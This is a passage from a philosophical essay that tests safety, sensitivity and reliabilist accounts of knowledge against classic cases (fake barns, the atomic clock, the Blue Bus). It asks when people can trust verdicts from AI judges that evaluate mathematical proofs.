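A theorem could not have been false, so whether a judge's belief in it is safe depends entirely on the verdicts the judge would give on other questions. Suppose the judge discussed earlier, whose 8 false acceptances all came from misquoted theorems, accepts a short algebra proof that quotes no theorems. If every proof in the test counts as similar, the judge could easily have given a false verdict, so its belief is unsafe. If only proofs that quote no theorems count, the belief may be safe. Anyone who says that the verdict gives knowledge of the theorem therefore has to specify which questions count as similar, and needs a better reason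 for that choice than the judge's good performance on them.

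## Do safety and sensitivity identify what is wrong with luck?

A condition on knowledge is too strong if it rules out people who plainly know, and too weak if it lets in people who are right by accident. Critics mostly object that sensitivity is too strong, but they object to safety on both grounds. Nearly all the evidence consists of invented cases, and philosophers disagree about several of them.

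### Knowing about things one has not checked

Ernie's bag of rubbish is the best-known objection to sensitivity. Fett (2018) notes in *Do Safety Failures Preclude Knowledge?* that Sosa made the case famous but took the idea from a 1987 paper by Jonathan Vogel. The objection extends to most inductive knowledge, which people infer from past regularities. Someone who left ice cubes in the sun this morning knows by the afternoon that they have melted, but she would still have believed this if some freak event had kept them frozen.

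A defender of sensitivity could say that Ernie knows only that the bag is very probably in the basement. Many people make the same concession about lottery tickets. But the defender would have to make it for most beliefs about things out of sight, which is a lot of knowledge to give up for one condition. Pritchard thinks that sensitivity focuses on the wrong worlds. To apply it, we find the nearest world where the bag gets stuck, however remote, and ignore all the closer worlds where Ernie is right.

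Safety was supposed to handle the chute case better than sensitivity, but Fett doubts that it does. The bag would snag if a piece of the tin wall came loose, and that would be a small change. Pritchard himself uses the lottery to argue that an improbable event can occur in a close possible world. If a snag is as close as a lottery win, Ernie's belief is unsafe, and the case no longer counts in favour of safety.

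Pritchard answers that the belief is safe if the bag could get stuck only through a significant change in the circumstances. Whether the belief is safe then depends on the condition of the chute. In a sound chute, a panel could work loose only after months of corrosion, but in a rusty one it could happen tonight, even if neither chute has ever failed. The answer seems right, but it means that a clean record does not establish how close the next failure is, whether for a chute or for an AI judge.

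### Danger that has passed, and danger that has not

In *Unsafe knowledge*, Comesaña (2005) argues that people can know things they could easily have got wrong. Andy is giving a Halloween party at a house that is hard to find, so he posts Judy at a crossroads to send guests down the left-hand road. He doesn't want Michael to come. If Judy sees Michael, she is to give him the same directions and then phone Andy, who will move the party to a house down the right-hand road. One guest seriously considers dressing up as Michael but decides against it at the last moment. Judy tells this guest to go left, and he believes her.

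The guest seems to know where the party is. Yet he could easily have arrived in disguise, heard the same words and been wrong.

Ram Neta and Guy Rohrbaugh had described a similar case in 2004. A man drinks a glass of water next to a woman who has just won the lottery. If she had lost, she would have spitefully added a tasteless toxin to the glass. He seems to know that he is drinking pure water, although she nearly lost. Neta and Rohrbaugh hold that because the threat was never realized, it does not make this a worse case of knowledge than any other.

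Bogardus (2012) agrees in *Knowledge Under Threat* that these people know, but he argues that their beliefs are safe because the danger had passed before they formed them. Suppose a householder finds a gas mask just as poison gas creeps under the door. She was in danger a moment ago, but with the mask on she can breathe normally. Likewise, once the guest has decided against the disguise, Judy's directions can no longer mislead him.

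Whether this reply works depends on whether a close world can have a different past. When we ask what would have happened if someone had dropped a glass, we normally hold everything before that moment fixed. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, for safety, worlds with a different past can also count as close. If so, the guest's near-disguise still counts against the safety of his belief. If not, it is hard to see why Henry's belief about the barn should be unsafe, since once he is looking at the real barn, the moment when he might have looked at a façade has passed too.

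Bogardus's own counterexample avoids the problem, because the danger lasts. The world's most accurate clock hangs in Smith's office at a cereal factory, and its sensor would fail if a radioactive isotope decayed nearby. Improbably, someone has left such an isotope beside it. The isotope could decay at any moment, which would freeze the clock at 8:22. Smith looks at the clock when she arrives each morning, between 8:20 and 8:25. Today she arrives at 8:22, the isotope has not yet decayed, and the clock is working perfectly.

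Bogardus thinks Smith clearly knows the time. Her evidence and eyesight are good, and the time itself causes the reading. But in many close worlds the clock has already frozen and she arrives a minute early or late, so her belief is unsafe. Bogardus compares a way of gaining knowledge to a bridge, which can be excellent even while in danger of collapse.

Users of AI judges could be in Smith's position. Suppose a company is about to replace the model behind a judge with a faulty update, and the switch could come at any minute. The mathematician submits her solution, and the old model checks it competently and accepts it. On Bogardus's view, she may well know that the solution is correct, even though the same judge might have given her a worthless verdict a minute later.

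Defenders of safety can reply that Smith's method is reading a working clock, not just reading a clock. In the worlds where the isotope has decayed, she uses a different method, so her mistakes there don't count. This saves the condition, but its defenders then need a rule for what the description of a method can include. If "reading a working clock" is allowed, "looking at a real barn" seems to be allowed too, and then Henry's belief is also safe. If we take this far enough, the mathematician's method becomes "believing the judge when it is right", which can never fail. Bogardus and Marxen have since turned the clock example into a recipe, which is to take the most virtuous method of forming beliefs one can imagine and put it under threat.

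### Never in danger, but right by accident

Other critics argue that a belief can be safe and still be true by accident. *A Causal Safety Criterion for Knowledge*, by Vandenburgh, collects several examples. In one, a man reads the correct temperature from a broken thermometer, but he could not easily have been wrong, because a hidden helper always adjusts the room to match the reading. In another, someone has stolen your phone, and the only suspects are Jake and Barbara. You conclude that Jake did it only because men commit nine in ten phone thefts. Jake did do it, and Barbara is so rich that stealing has never crossed her mind, so she isn't the thief in any close world. Your belief is safe, but you don't know that Jake is guilty.

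Williams and Sinhababu, in *The Backward Clock, Truth-Tracking, and Safety*, use one example against both conditions. A clock that has always kept perfect time is built to run backwards for a single hour, from four o'clock to five. At four its hands jump to five and start moving back. Someone wakes from a nap at half past four, the one moment in the hour when the clock is right, and reads the correct time. Her belief is sensitive, because the clock would have shown a different time if it had not been half past four. Her belief is also safe, because whenever this clock shows half past four, that is the correct time.

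Globalised safety deals with this case because it also covers the other beliefs she could have formed. At 4:31 the clock would have shown 4:29, and she would have believed it, falsely. But globalised safety does not deal with the thermometer case, because the helper matches the room to any reading, so every belief the man could form in this way would be true.

An AI judge can have a helper too, such as the hidden program that deletes wrong solutions before they reach a judge that accepts everything. The mathematician's beliefs are then safe because of the program, not the judge's verdicts. Hiller and Neta (2007) conclude in *Safety and epistemic luck* that safety does not properly express the idea that knowledge excludes luck. They propose a similar alternative and find that it fails too.

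### The dispute over fake barns

Henry's barn case matters because his eyesight and evidence are as good as anyone's. If he lacks knowledge, the reason must be his surroundings, and safety explains how they prevent him from knowing. But the argument could become circular if we cite the case to support safety and then cite safety to show that Henry doesn't know. It would help if people agreed about the case without appealing to safety.

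Safety and sensitivity do not identify what is wrong with luck. In *The Real Guide to Fake Barns* (2005), Tamar Gendler and John Hawthorne varied the fake-barn story and showed how unstable people's intuitions about it are. Intuitions easily waver if the façades are in the next valley, or if Henry's road would never have taken him past one. The paper's subtitle, *A Catalogue of Gifts for Your Epistemic Enemies*, hints at an odd consequence. If nearby fakes destroy knowledge, you could take away a rival's knowledge by putting some up near her home, without changing her eyesight or her evidence.

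Colaço, Buckwalter and colleagues, in *Epistemic Intuitions in Fake-Barn Thought Experiments*, gave a version of the fake-barn story to 234 members of the public, recruited in the streets of New Brunswick, New Jersey, and in New York parks. They analysed the answers of the 169 who understood it. In the story, a tornado has destroyed most of the houses in a district, and the townspeople have put up façades to keep attracting tourists. Gerald drives through with his son and points out a cow and then one of the few real houses. Participants rated whether he knew what he had seen, from 0 ("doesn't know") to 6 ("knows").

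| | Cow | Real house among façades |
|---|---|---|
| Gerald has not yet passed any façades | 5.05 | 4.11 |
| Gerald has already passed many façades | 5.19 | 4.51 |
| Participants aged 30 or under | 4.93 | 4.89 |
| Participants over 30 | 5.34 | 3.64 |

People were less willing to say that Gerald knew about the house, but on average they still leaned towards saying so. Whether he had already driven past façades made no significant difference. Younger participants judged the house case almost exactly as they judged the cow case, and all the doubt came from older participants.

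The age effect did not replicate when Bergenholtz, Busch and Praëm (2021), in *Further Insights on Fake-Barn Cases and Intuition Variation*, put the same story to American users of an online work platform and analysed 348 answers. 65.8% of respondents said that Gerald knew he had seen a house, and the figure was the same for people above and below the median age of 35. Women said so more often than men (72.2% against 59.8%). Willingness to take risks did not explain the answers.

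It would be hasty to conclude that Henry knows. Bergenholtz and colleagues also asked 225 of the participants whether Gerald knew that he had seen more than one real house. He had seen only one, and the others were façades, yet 29.3% said that he knew. These people may use "know" for anything that seems certain to the person concerned, or they may have answered from Gerald's point of view. Of the 225, 145 (64%) had credited Gerald with knowledge of the one real house. Among the 159 who did not also credit him with "knowing" the falsehood, the figure was 85, or about 53%. Philosophers are divided as well, and William Lycan, for one, holds a view on which Henry knows. This case should probably not count for much, either for or against a theory of knowledge.

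### Competence, causes and lucky knowledge

Sosa, who once defended safety, now explains knowledge through competence. He compares a belief to an archer's shot, which is accurate if it hits the target, adroit if it is skilful, and apt if it hits the target because it is skilful. If one gust blows a skilful shot off course and another blows it back, the shot is accurate and adroit but not apt. Sosa holds that knowledge is apt belief, in which a person reaches the truth through competence. The man with the broken thermometer does not reach the truth this way, because the helper makes him right.

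A shot can be apt even if a gust could easily have spoiled it, and Sosa accepts that a belief can likewise be apt without being safe. In his example, a man in ordinary white light sees that a surface is red, though a prankster might just as easily have shown him a white surface under red light. Sosa credits the man with knowledge, though only of a basic kind that he calls "animal" knowledge, and on this view Henry would have it too.

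The trouble with this account is that people often learn things with little competence of their own. In an example from Jennifer Lackey, a visitor to Chicago asks a passer-by for directions to a famous tower and gets correct ones. The visitor now knows the way, but most of the credit belongs to the passer-by. Anyone who relies on an AI judge is in a similar position.

Pritchard therefore weakens the ability condition and keeps the safety condition. On his view, a person knows something if her belief is safe and its success is to a significant degree due to her cognitive ability. The visitor, who chose a sensible person to ask, meets both conditions. The man with the thermometer fails the ability condition, and Henry fails the safety condition. But Pritchard's account still faces every objection to safety as a necessary condition, including the case of Smith and her atomic clock.

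Vandenburgh drops the comparison of worlds and looks at causes. Suppose a man sees what looks like a sheep. Let A stand for the appearance of a sheep and S for the presence of one. U is anything else that produces the appearance, such as a woolly dog, and U′ is anything that prevents a real sheep from producing it, such as fog. Then

A = (S and not U′) or U.

The man seems to see a sheep if there is a sheep and nothing hides it, or if something else causes the appearance. A possible error counts against him only if it is actually happening or if its probability, given his evidence, is above some threshold. His belief is causally safe if it is true in every situation compatible with his evidence where no errors occur other than those that count against him.

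This handles the hard cases well. In the broken thermometer case, the error is actually happening, so the helper's intervention does not turn the belief into knowledge. The party guest and Smith pass, because nothing has gone wrong and such mishaps are rare. The verdict on fake barns depends on the area counted, since things that look like barns are seldom façades worldwide but usually are in Henry's district. Vandenburgh prefers the local count, which would mean that Henry does not know.

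The result depends heavily on where one counts, though. If one counts very locally, the chance that the atomic clock has frozen is high, and Smith's belief fails the test. Vandenburgh replies that the probability should match what one would find by sampling clocks in the area, not by rerunning this one morning. The threshold for ignoring a risk can also let very improbable beliefs count as safe. Suppose fifty people promise to come to a party and each has an independent 10% chance of dropping out. If 10% is low enough to ignore, the host's belief that all fifty will come can be causally safe, although the chance of that is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

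| Case | Sosa: competence | Pritchard: ability and safety | Vandenburgh: causal safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party guest | Can know | Depends on whether the danger had passed | Can know |
| Atomic clock | Can know | Cannot know, unless the method includes a working clock | Can know |
| Thermometer with a helper | Cannot know | Cannot know | Cannot know |
| Henry's barn | Can know | Cannot know | Cannot know, on the local count |

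Stephen Hetherington rejects the assumption that all these accounts share. He argues that knowledge can include luck, even in Gettier's own cases. On his view, the man who reads the stopped clock at the right moment knows the time, though he could easily have failed to know it. Hetherington thinks we deny the man knowledge because we imagine away the coincidence that makes his belief true, even though it is part of the case. In a published debate, Pritchard replied that knowledge is compatible with luck in having the evidence, as with the bank teller, but not with luck in whether the belief is true.

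Ordinary usage supports Pritchard about the clock, since hardly anyone would say that the man knows the time. But Hetherington is right that "could easily have failed" does not mean "failed", which is why the atomic clock case is difficult.

### What remains for someone who relies on verdicts

The mathematician wants to use her solution only if it is correct, but the judge's "accept" looks the same whether or not the judge has made a mistake. If the judge could easily have accepted a wrong solution here, a further check might catch an error that the verdict would not reveal. So she has reason to be cautious when the judge could easily have been wrong, whether or not knowledge requires safety. The counterexamples don't establish this conclusion, but they are a good way to test the argument for it.

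If a colleague told Smith about the isotope, she would be sensible to look at her phone, even if the clock was working when she read it. One might object that Smith knows the time, and that someone who knows a thing has no reason to check it. But once she hears the news she may no longer know the time, in which case the objection no longer applies. Before she hears it, the isotope bears on what she should do but she cannot act on it, just as a driver cannot act on ice she hasn't noticed. The argument is therefore useful only to people who can find out how their judge goes wrong.

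The case of the party guest shows that timing matters. If he knew the whole story, including that he had come without the disguise, he would have no reason to doubt Judy, because he would know that the danger had passed. Users of an AI judge rarely know enough to be sure of that.

The lottery is a harder test. A win is a close possibility, but nobody should spend an afternoon checking a ticket that has a one-in-a-million chance of winning a small prize. How much caution an error deserves depends on how probable it is and how much harm it would do, not just on how close it is. In the test of 1,000 solutions, 8 of the 578 accepted ones (1.4%) were wrong. If using a wrong solution would waste 100 hours of the mathematician's time, the expected loss is about 1.4 hours, so an hour-long check that would certainly find the error is worthwhile. If it would waste only 10 hours, the expected loss is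 about eight minutes, and the same check is not worthwhile.

Closeness still matters, because the 1.4% may not apply to the solution in front of her. The judge that looks only at layout has the same figure, but if her students all write tidily, a far higher proportion of the solutions it accepts could be wrong. She can work out what to look for by asking which small change would have led to a wrong "accept", but not from the overall rate alone.

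The thermometer case shows that the argument can also miss a reason for caution. While the helper is at work, the man could not easily go wrong, so the argument gives him no reason to be cautious. But his good results depend on a helper he doesn't know about, and they will stop if he carries the thermometer into another room. The mathematician who unknowingly relies on the hidden program is in the same position, because someone may switch it off.

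## Is reliability enough for trust in an AI system?

A company choosing between two AI judges will normally compare their error rates, without considering whether each judge would still be right if circumstances were slightly different. A respected theory supports this practice. It holds that a belief is justified if the method that produced it usually produces true beliefs. Critics accept that an AI system can be right nearly every time but deny that this is enough to make it trustworthy.

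### Justification from a reliable process

In *What Is Justified Belief?*, Goldman (1979) tried to explain what makes a belief justified without using "justified", "good grounds" or similar terms. He argued that justification depends on what causes the belief. In one of his examples, Nelson believes a complicated mathematical truth. Because such a truth could not have been false, his belief could not have been wrong. But he reached it through utterly confused reasoning, so it is plainly unjustified.

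Perception, memory and sound reasoning mostly produce true beliefs, while wishful thinking and guesswork often produce false ones. According to Goldman's process reliabilism, a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) notes that he left the required share of true beliefs vague. It must be well above half but need not be 100%. Good reasoning can't be expected to give true conclusions from false premises, so Goldman had a second principle, under which an inferred belief is justified if the beliefs it starts from are justified and that kind of reasoning usually leads from true premises to true conclusions.

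The mathematician infers that a solution is correct from the fact that the judge accepted it. In the test of 1,000 solutions, this inference would have been right 570 times out of 578. A reliabilist argument for trusting the judge could run as follows:

1. A belief is justified if a reliable process produced it.
2. Believing what this judge accepts is a reliable process.
3. A person may trust a source if the beliefs she gets from it are justified.
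4. So the mathematician may trust the judge.

Laurence BonJour's best-known objection is to the first premise. Norman has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance but no evidence that he, or anyone, could have it. One day it leads him to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York, but the belief hardly seems justified. A mathematician who believed an excellent AI judge while knowing nothing about its record would be rather like Norman. Some reliabilists reply that a further condition is needed. Goldman later replied that people call a belief justified when it comes from a process on their mental list of reliable ones, and clairvoyance isn't on the list.

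The third premise matters more here. The man who reads the stopped clock uses a method that nearly always works, so a reliabilist can say his belief is justified and still deny that he knows the time. Anyone who thinks trust requires knowledge will therefore reject the third premise, however good the judge's record is.

### Durán's indicators of reliability

The second premise is hard to check by looking inside the system. The philosopher Paul Humphreys called a process epistemically opaque to a person who does not know everything about it that bears on whether its result is justified. Large AI models are opaque in this sense to everyone. *Beyond Transparency* (Durán, 2026) argues that we can still be justified in believing their outputs. On Durán's theory, computational reliabilism, an output is justified if a reliable system generated it, and the evidence of reliability comes mostly from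 outside the system's inner workings. Durán compares trusting such a system to trusting a microscope, which we do because of the optics behind its design, the observer's skill and a scientific community that can assess the observer's reports.

Durán sorts the evidence into three types of indicator. The examples in the last column apply them to a judge of proofs.

| Indicator | What it covers | Example |
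|---|---|---|
| Technical performance | Error rates, data, coding, maintenance | The judge's false acceptance rate, and how much its verdicts vary between runs |
| Scientific practice | How well the system implements the relevant concepts and theories | Whether the marking instructions describe what makes a proof valid |
| Social construction of reliability | Debate, replication and scrutiny by wider communities | Whether outside mathematicians have examined the judge's verdicts |

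Durán therefore also requires more than a good score. In 2016, the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on more than 1,850 ID photographs to classify people as criminals or non-criminals by their faces. It scored 0.954 on a standard measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. When they retrained it on randomly assigned labels, it did no better than chance, which suggested that the original result was not due to overfitting. Durán still considers the system unreliable, because nothing in it reflects any theory of what crime is or why people commit it.

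Durán means more by "reliable" than "usually right", which makes this verdict less surprising. Following the philosopher William Alston, he takes reliability to be a propensity, so a reliable method is one that would usually give good results over an appropriate range of cases, including cases that never occur. This brings him much closer to the defenders of safety than the word "reliabilism" suggests. It also makes the theory harder to apply, because someone has to say which range is appropriate, which is especially hard when a judge moves to new kinds of cases.

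An earlier version of the theory listed four sources of reliability: formal checks and validation, robustness tests, a history of successful use, and expert knowledge. Grote, Genin and Sullivan object in *Reliability in Machine Learning* that the last two assume a field already has sound norms for using the system, while machine learning tends to disrupt those norms when it arrives. Judges in criminal courts, for instance, disagree about how much weight to give an algorithm's estimate of risk. The theory may therefore presuppose the understanding it should provide. If mathematicians approve of an AI evaluator only because its scores are high, their approval adds little evidence beyond the scores.

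### Rare errors with serious consequences

Humphreys himself came to doubt that reliabilism suits neural networks. He described statistically insignificant but serious errors, which are so rare that they barely change a system's error rate, yet so bad that a single one seems to discredit the system. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) gives the example of the Ariane 5 rocket, which destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch. Its guidance software failed because the rocket's horizontal velocity was too large for the number format used to store it. The engineers had reused the software from Ariane 4, where it had always worked.

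Durán replies to Humphreys by separating random errors from systematic ones. If a serious error is a glitch, the user has had bad luck and can still regard the system as reliable. The user can check by running the system again under similar conditions. If the same serious error recurs in independent runs, it is very unlikely to be a glitch. For example, if a judge accepted any wrong proof at random 2% of the time, the chance of it accepting the same wrong proof in two independent runs would be 1 in 2,500.

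For systematic errors, Durán proposes three remedies:

- If conditions have changed, suspend confidence in the system until the old conditions return or someone adapts it. A face-recognition system that fails on people in masks may still be reliable for uncovered faces.
- If the indicator was a bad one, replace it. Wu and Zhang's facial measurements should give way to social, economic and psychological accounts of crime.
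- If an indicator was missing, let the relevant community scrutinise the output and overrule it. NarxCare, a system that scores patients' risk of misusing opioids, wrongly flagged a woman because her pets' prescriptions were in her name. Her doctors could have found this out by checking her medical history.

These are sensible responses to a known error, and they would let the mathematician keep relying on her judge for short algebra proofs after learning that it misses misquoted theorems. But they are less useful before anyone has found an error. Rerunning the judge doesn't help her then, because it would give the same answer twice whether it was correct or had a blind spot. Engineers also can't relaunch a rocket to check whether it explodes again. Durán accepts this point about Ariane 5 and treats it as a case of engineers relying on the wrong indicator. He also concedes that his conditions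 will probably not cover every serious error, although he thinks any theory of when to believe algorithms would face the same difficulty.

### The person reading the output, and what is at stake

Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, accept much of computational reliabilism but think it assigns reliability to the wrong thing. In their view, the whole process that leads to a person's belief has to be reliable, including how the person interprets the output. Their main example is a rescue robot that maps radiation for the police. The map is designed for radiation from solid objects, so an officer who doesn't know this could misread it in a contaminated laboratory. When the robot's screen shows "door, 100%", a novice may take it to mean that there is certainly a door, while a developer will be more cautious.

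The same judge can therefore be part of processes that differ in reliability. Suppose all 8 of its false acceptances came from misquoted theorems. A user who believes every acceptance will be right 98.6% of the time on the test solutions it accepts. A user who knows about the flaw and correctly checks every quoted theorem will reject those 8 and be right about the remaining 570. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) applies a related idea to teams. It treats complementarity, where a person and an AI system do better together than either would alone, as another indicator of reliability.

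Schmidt and Blatt also argue that the required level of reliability rises with the stakes. In their example, someone sees a long queue at the bank on Friday and drives home, remembering that the bank opens on Saturdays. If a late deposit would cost her a small fine, we may say that she knows the bank will be open. If it would be disastrous, we may say that she doesn't know and should check. Philosophers who deny that stakes affect knowledge could say that she knows equally well in both cases but has more reason to double-check in the second. On either view, someone relying on an AI judge has more reason to check its judgements when a mistake would be more serious.

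Most users can't assess a complex system themselves, so Schmidt and Blatt want independent certifiers to assess it for them. The certifiers would need a "construction model", which describes the system's main parts, the design choices, the problems the developers foresaw and what they did about them. Computational reliabilism was supposed to avoid the need to look inside the system, but requiring a construction model brings back some of that need.

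### Trust as being in a position to know

In *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, Vandenburgh argues against the third premise. He takes trusting an algorithm to mean treating its output as sufficient for belief, with no further inquiry. He then argues that we should believe something, stop inquiring and act on it only if we know it. An algorithm therefore deserves trust only if its users are in a position to know that its outputs are correct. A high proportion of correct outputs isn't enough for this, because knowledge requires being right for the right reason and in a way that couldn't easily have gone wrong.

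His main support comes from a case that legal philosophers have discussed since the 1980s. A bus causes a crash, and the only evidence about who owns it is that the Blue Bus company runs 80% of the city's buses. Blaming Blue Bus in every such case would be right far more often than wrong. Yet it seems wrong to close the investigation and make the company pay, because its share of the buses has no direct bearing on who caused this crash. Vandenburgh thinks some accurate algorithms provide the same kind of evidence. If 2% of patients have a disease, a program that labels every patient healthy is 98% accurate, even though it uses no information about any individual patient.

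One could object that we have special reasons not to punish on statistics alone. If courts did, Blue Bus would pay for every unwitnessed crash, and its smaller competitors would have little reason to drive carefully. These reasons concern fairness and incentives rather than knowledge, and they don't apply to a mathematician deciding whether to use a proof. The general claim that we should act only on what we know also seems too strong, since people sensibly take umbrellas when they don't know that it will rain.

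The comparison with AI judges is also imperfect. Blue Bus has 80% of the buses whether or not it caused the crash, but a judge reads the particular solution and is 47.5 times as likely to accept it if it is right than if it is wrong. In this respect the judge is more like an eyewitness, who can also be mistaken. A judge that responds only to layout is somewhere between the market share and the eyewitness, because it looks at the solution but not at whether the argument works.

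The argument is most convincing in its account of trust. If trusting a judge means stopping all further inquiry, its average performance on past cases is a poor reason to do so when one could easily learn more about the case at hand. But people can also rely on a judge provisionally, which needs a weaker justification.

### Pritchard's case against generative AI

Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, reaches a similar conclusion through his safety condition. He first sets aside trust in the sense in which we trust a friend. That requires an informant who believes what they say, and he thinks that generative AI doesn't understand its outputs and so cannot believe them. This leaves the kind of trust that a skydiver has in a parachute. The argument then runs:

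1. To trust something is, at least, to rely on it for some outcome.
2. Relying on it is appropriate only if the outcome is safe, meaning that it could not easily fail to happen.
3. Generative AI usually gives true information but could easily give false information.
4. So it isn't appropriate to trust generative AI as a source of information.
5. Knowledge also requires safety, so a belief based only on trust in generative AI isn't knowledge.

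Pritchard disagrees with reliabilism in the second premise. He says that nobody should trust a parachute with a design flaw that makes it nearly fail whenever someone pulls the cord, even if it opens 99% of the time.

Nobody should jump with a parachute that fails 1% of the time, but the 1% chance of death is already reason enough to refuse it. To see whether fragility gives a further reason, we have to compare parachutes that are equally likely to fail. Suppose every parachute from one factory has a weak strap that nearly tears on each jump, and does tear on 1% of them. A second factory makes sturdy parachutes but accidentally sews 1% of them shut. A skydiver who must take one at random has no reason to prefer either factory. If the weak straps tore only once in a billion jumps, she should choose the first factory, even though its straps always came close to tearing.

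So fragility doesn't seem to be a danger beyond the probability of failure, but we can learn from it how that probability might change. A heavier jumper or a sudden gust could make a weak strap far more likely to tear, whereas looking inside the pack would reveal the parachutes that are sewn shut. Someone who knows only the 99% figure would miss both facts. Pritchard argues that skydivers carry a reserve parachute so that failure could not easily happen, not because the main one is unreliable. Probability also explains the practice, because if each parachute fails independently on 1% of jumps, both fail on one jump in 10,000. But if both have the same kind of weak strap, a gust that tears one may also tear the other.

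This undermines the parachute example as an argument that appropriate reliance requires more than a high enough probability. The lottery case separately supports the claim about knowledge.

### Would human experts pass?

Experts also make mistakes, but Pritchard argues that his standard doesn't rule them out, because they go wrong in a different way from generative AI. An expert who says something false was either trying to tell the truth or trying to hide it. When generative AI invents a fact or a source, Pritchard thinks it shows what the historian Johan Fredrikzon calls "epistemic indifference". Its training makes true answers the default, but nothing ensures that it gives them.

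However, the safety condition concerns how easily a belief could be false, not the motive behind it. A tired examiner who sincerely wants to mark every proof correctly can easily overlook a slip in the last one of the day. Caring about the truth may make errors less likely, but how much less is a factual question whose answer will differ between examiners. Vandenburgh accepts that his standard applies to people too. He would not trust someone who says what they know 90% of the time and makes things up the other 10%.

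Pritchard's example of a good source also shows that more than motive matters. He says that reading the lottery result in a respected newspaper gives knowledge because such newspapers go to great lengths to print the right numbers. They do this largely through checking procedures, which a company can also put around an AI system. A standard strict enough to exclude every AI system that sometimes errs will also exclude many experts, and some AI judges may meet a standard lenient enough to include a careful examiner.

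### Do fabrication and indifference apply to a judge?

Pritchard's third premise describes current systems, but he gives no error rates for them. Part of his evidence is that tiny changes to an image can make an AI system describe it wrongly. The 2019 study he cites for this, by Su and colleagues, tested image classifiers rather than systems that write answers. He also observes that chatbots usually withdraw a false claim as soon as someone challenges it. That could indicate indifference to the truth, but an honest person who notices a mistake does the same. It would be better evidence of indifference if chatbots gave up true claims just as readily.

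How easily a system fabricates also depends on how it works. A system that recalls references from training can invent a plausible title. It has less opportunity to do so if it must retrieve a document before citing it, though it can still misreport what the document contains. Pritchard doubts that agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, will escape the problem, because developers build them on generative AI. But if an agent has to run its proof through a sound proof checker before presenting it, an invalid proof can't easily get through, even though a language model wrote it.

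A system can be safe, meaning that it could not easily be wrong, without caring about truth. A good thermometer in normal conditions is safe in this sense. Pritchard (2026) argues in *AI and Bullshit* that AI is "not really even indifferent to the truth", because indifference is an attitude and AI has no motives. The other paper's talk of indifference is therefore best read as a claim about how these systems produce answers. *AI and Bullshit* gives a clearer version of that claim, on which people form beliefs in response to the world, whereas AI learns from what people have written about it.

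This is a better reason to worry about a chatbot answering from memory than about a judge marking a proof. The judge can see everything that makes the proof valid or invalid, apart from the theorems the proof quotes. A judge that answers only "accept" or "reject" also cannot invent a source in its verdict, though it can accept a proof that relies on an invented theorem. Showing that such a judge is unsafe would require evidence about its false acceptances and what triggers them. The judge that looks only at layout would fail because of that shortcut, not because it is generative AI.

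Pritchard's conclusion is also narrower than his title. He denies only that people can gain knowledge by relying on a generative AI's word alone. Someone who expects errors, checks the output and finds independent support can have a safe belief. The mathematician who looks up the quoted theorems before using a proof may therefore know that the proof is correct, even by Pritchard's standard. Such checks add less if they would miss the same errors as the judge.

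### Strange errors

An expert and an AI system with the same error rate may make very different mistakes. *Learning to Live with Strange Error* (Rathkopf and Heinrichs, 2023) defines a strange error as one that results from a change in the input that people would not notice or would think irrelevant, and that would strike them as radically wrong if they knew the right answer. For example, researchers altered a photograph of a panda so slightly that it looked the same, and a neural network labelled it a gibbon with 99% confidence. Strange errors also happen without anyone trying to cause them.

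Rathkopf and Heinrichs imagine an oncologist who is right in 950 of 1,000 cases and an AI system that is right in 990. The oncologist judges a patient eligible for chemotherapy, but the AI system classifies her as ineligible. On a simple reliabilist view, the AI system's answer is better justified because its error rate is lower. Rathkopf and Heinrichs reply that the kind of errors matters as well as the rate. We can usually ignore this with human experts because we make similar mistakes ourselves and have a rough idea of what to expect, but we don't have that idea with AI.

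They are right that the nature of the errors matters, but this reply gives the numbers too little weight. Suppose the oncologist and the AI make their errors independently, at the same rates for eligible and ineligible patients. The AI alone is right in 0.99 × 0.05, or 4.95%, of all cases, and the oncologist alone is right in 0.95 × 0.01, or 0.95%. When they disagree, the AI is therefore right about 84% of the time. That is a good reason to lean towards its answer, but the 16% chance that it is wrong is much higher than its overall error rate of 1%. If there is time for another test, the disagreement is a reason to do it, even if neither makes strange errors.

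Humphreys suggests counting a model as reliable only if none of its outputs is further from the truth than some fixed limit. Rathkopf and Heinrichs point out that testing could never establish this, because an untested input might always produce an error beyond the limit. The rule might also make hospitals replace an accurate system that makes strange mistakes with a less accurate alternative. With the figures above, choosing the oncologist over the system would mean 40 more errors per 1,000 patients. Vandenburgh doubts that strangeness matters in itself, since mistaking papier-mâché for a barn is also strange to someone who thinks about what objects are made of. On this view, it matters how likely one is to meet such a case.

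The strangeness of an error can still affect how much harm it does. A person reading the output would immediately notice a cube labelled "hippopotamus", but might not notice a diagnosis of meningitis when the patient has a brain tumour. If nobody reads the output, as when an AI judge's scores go straight into training, even an absurd error can pass unnoticed.

Rathkopf and Heinrichs are unsure whether a yes-or-no answer can be radically wrong, since there is only one wrong answer. But a judge's mistake can be absurd because of what it accepts. Accepting a proof with a subtle gap is an ordinary mistake, while accepting a blank page would be a strange one, even though the verdict is "accept" in both cases.

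### One case or the average

A patient needs her own diagnosis to be right, and it is little comfort to her that the system was right about the other 990 people. Researchers who use a judge to rank AI systems can tolerate some wrong verdicts. Suppose system A solves 70% of 10,000 problems and system B solves 60% of the same problems, and the judge again accepts 95% of right answers and 2% of wrong ones. It accepts 6,650 + 60 = 6,710 answers from A and 5,700 + 80 = 5,780 from B. The judge gets 790 verdicts wrong, but A still leads by 930 accepted answers. The safety of the researchers' belief that A is better does not depend on any single verdict being safe, because a few hundred errors either way would not change the order.

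This works only if the judge treats both systems alike. Suppose B writes its wrong answers in a tidy layout that biases the judge, which accepts 30% of them instead of 2%. The judge then accepts 5,700 + 1,200 = 6,900 answers from B, and B ranks first despite being the worse system. Checking more answers would not help, since the same bias would affect them. For a ranking, a low overall error rate matters less than whether the errors favour one system.

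Even over a large number of cases, individual errors matter as well as the average. A filter that checks a million chatbot replies for instructions on building weapons may be wrong about very few of them, but blocking a harmless reply by mistake doesn't make up for letting a dangerous one through.

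## How can we tell whether a judge is right for the right reason?

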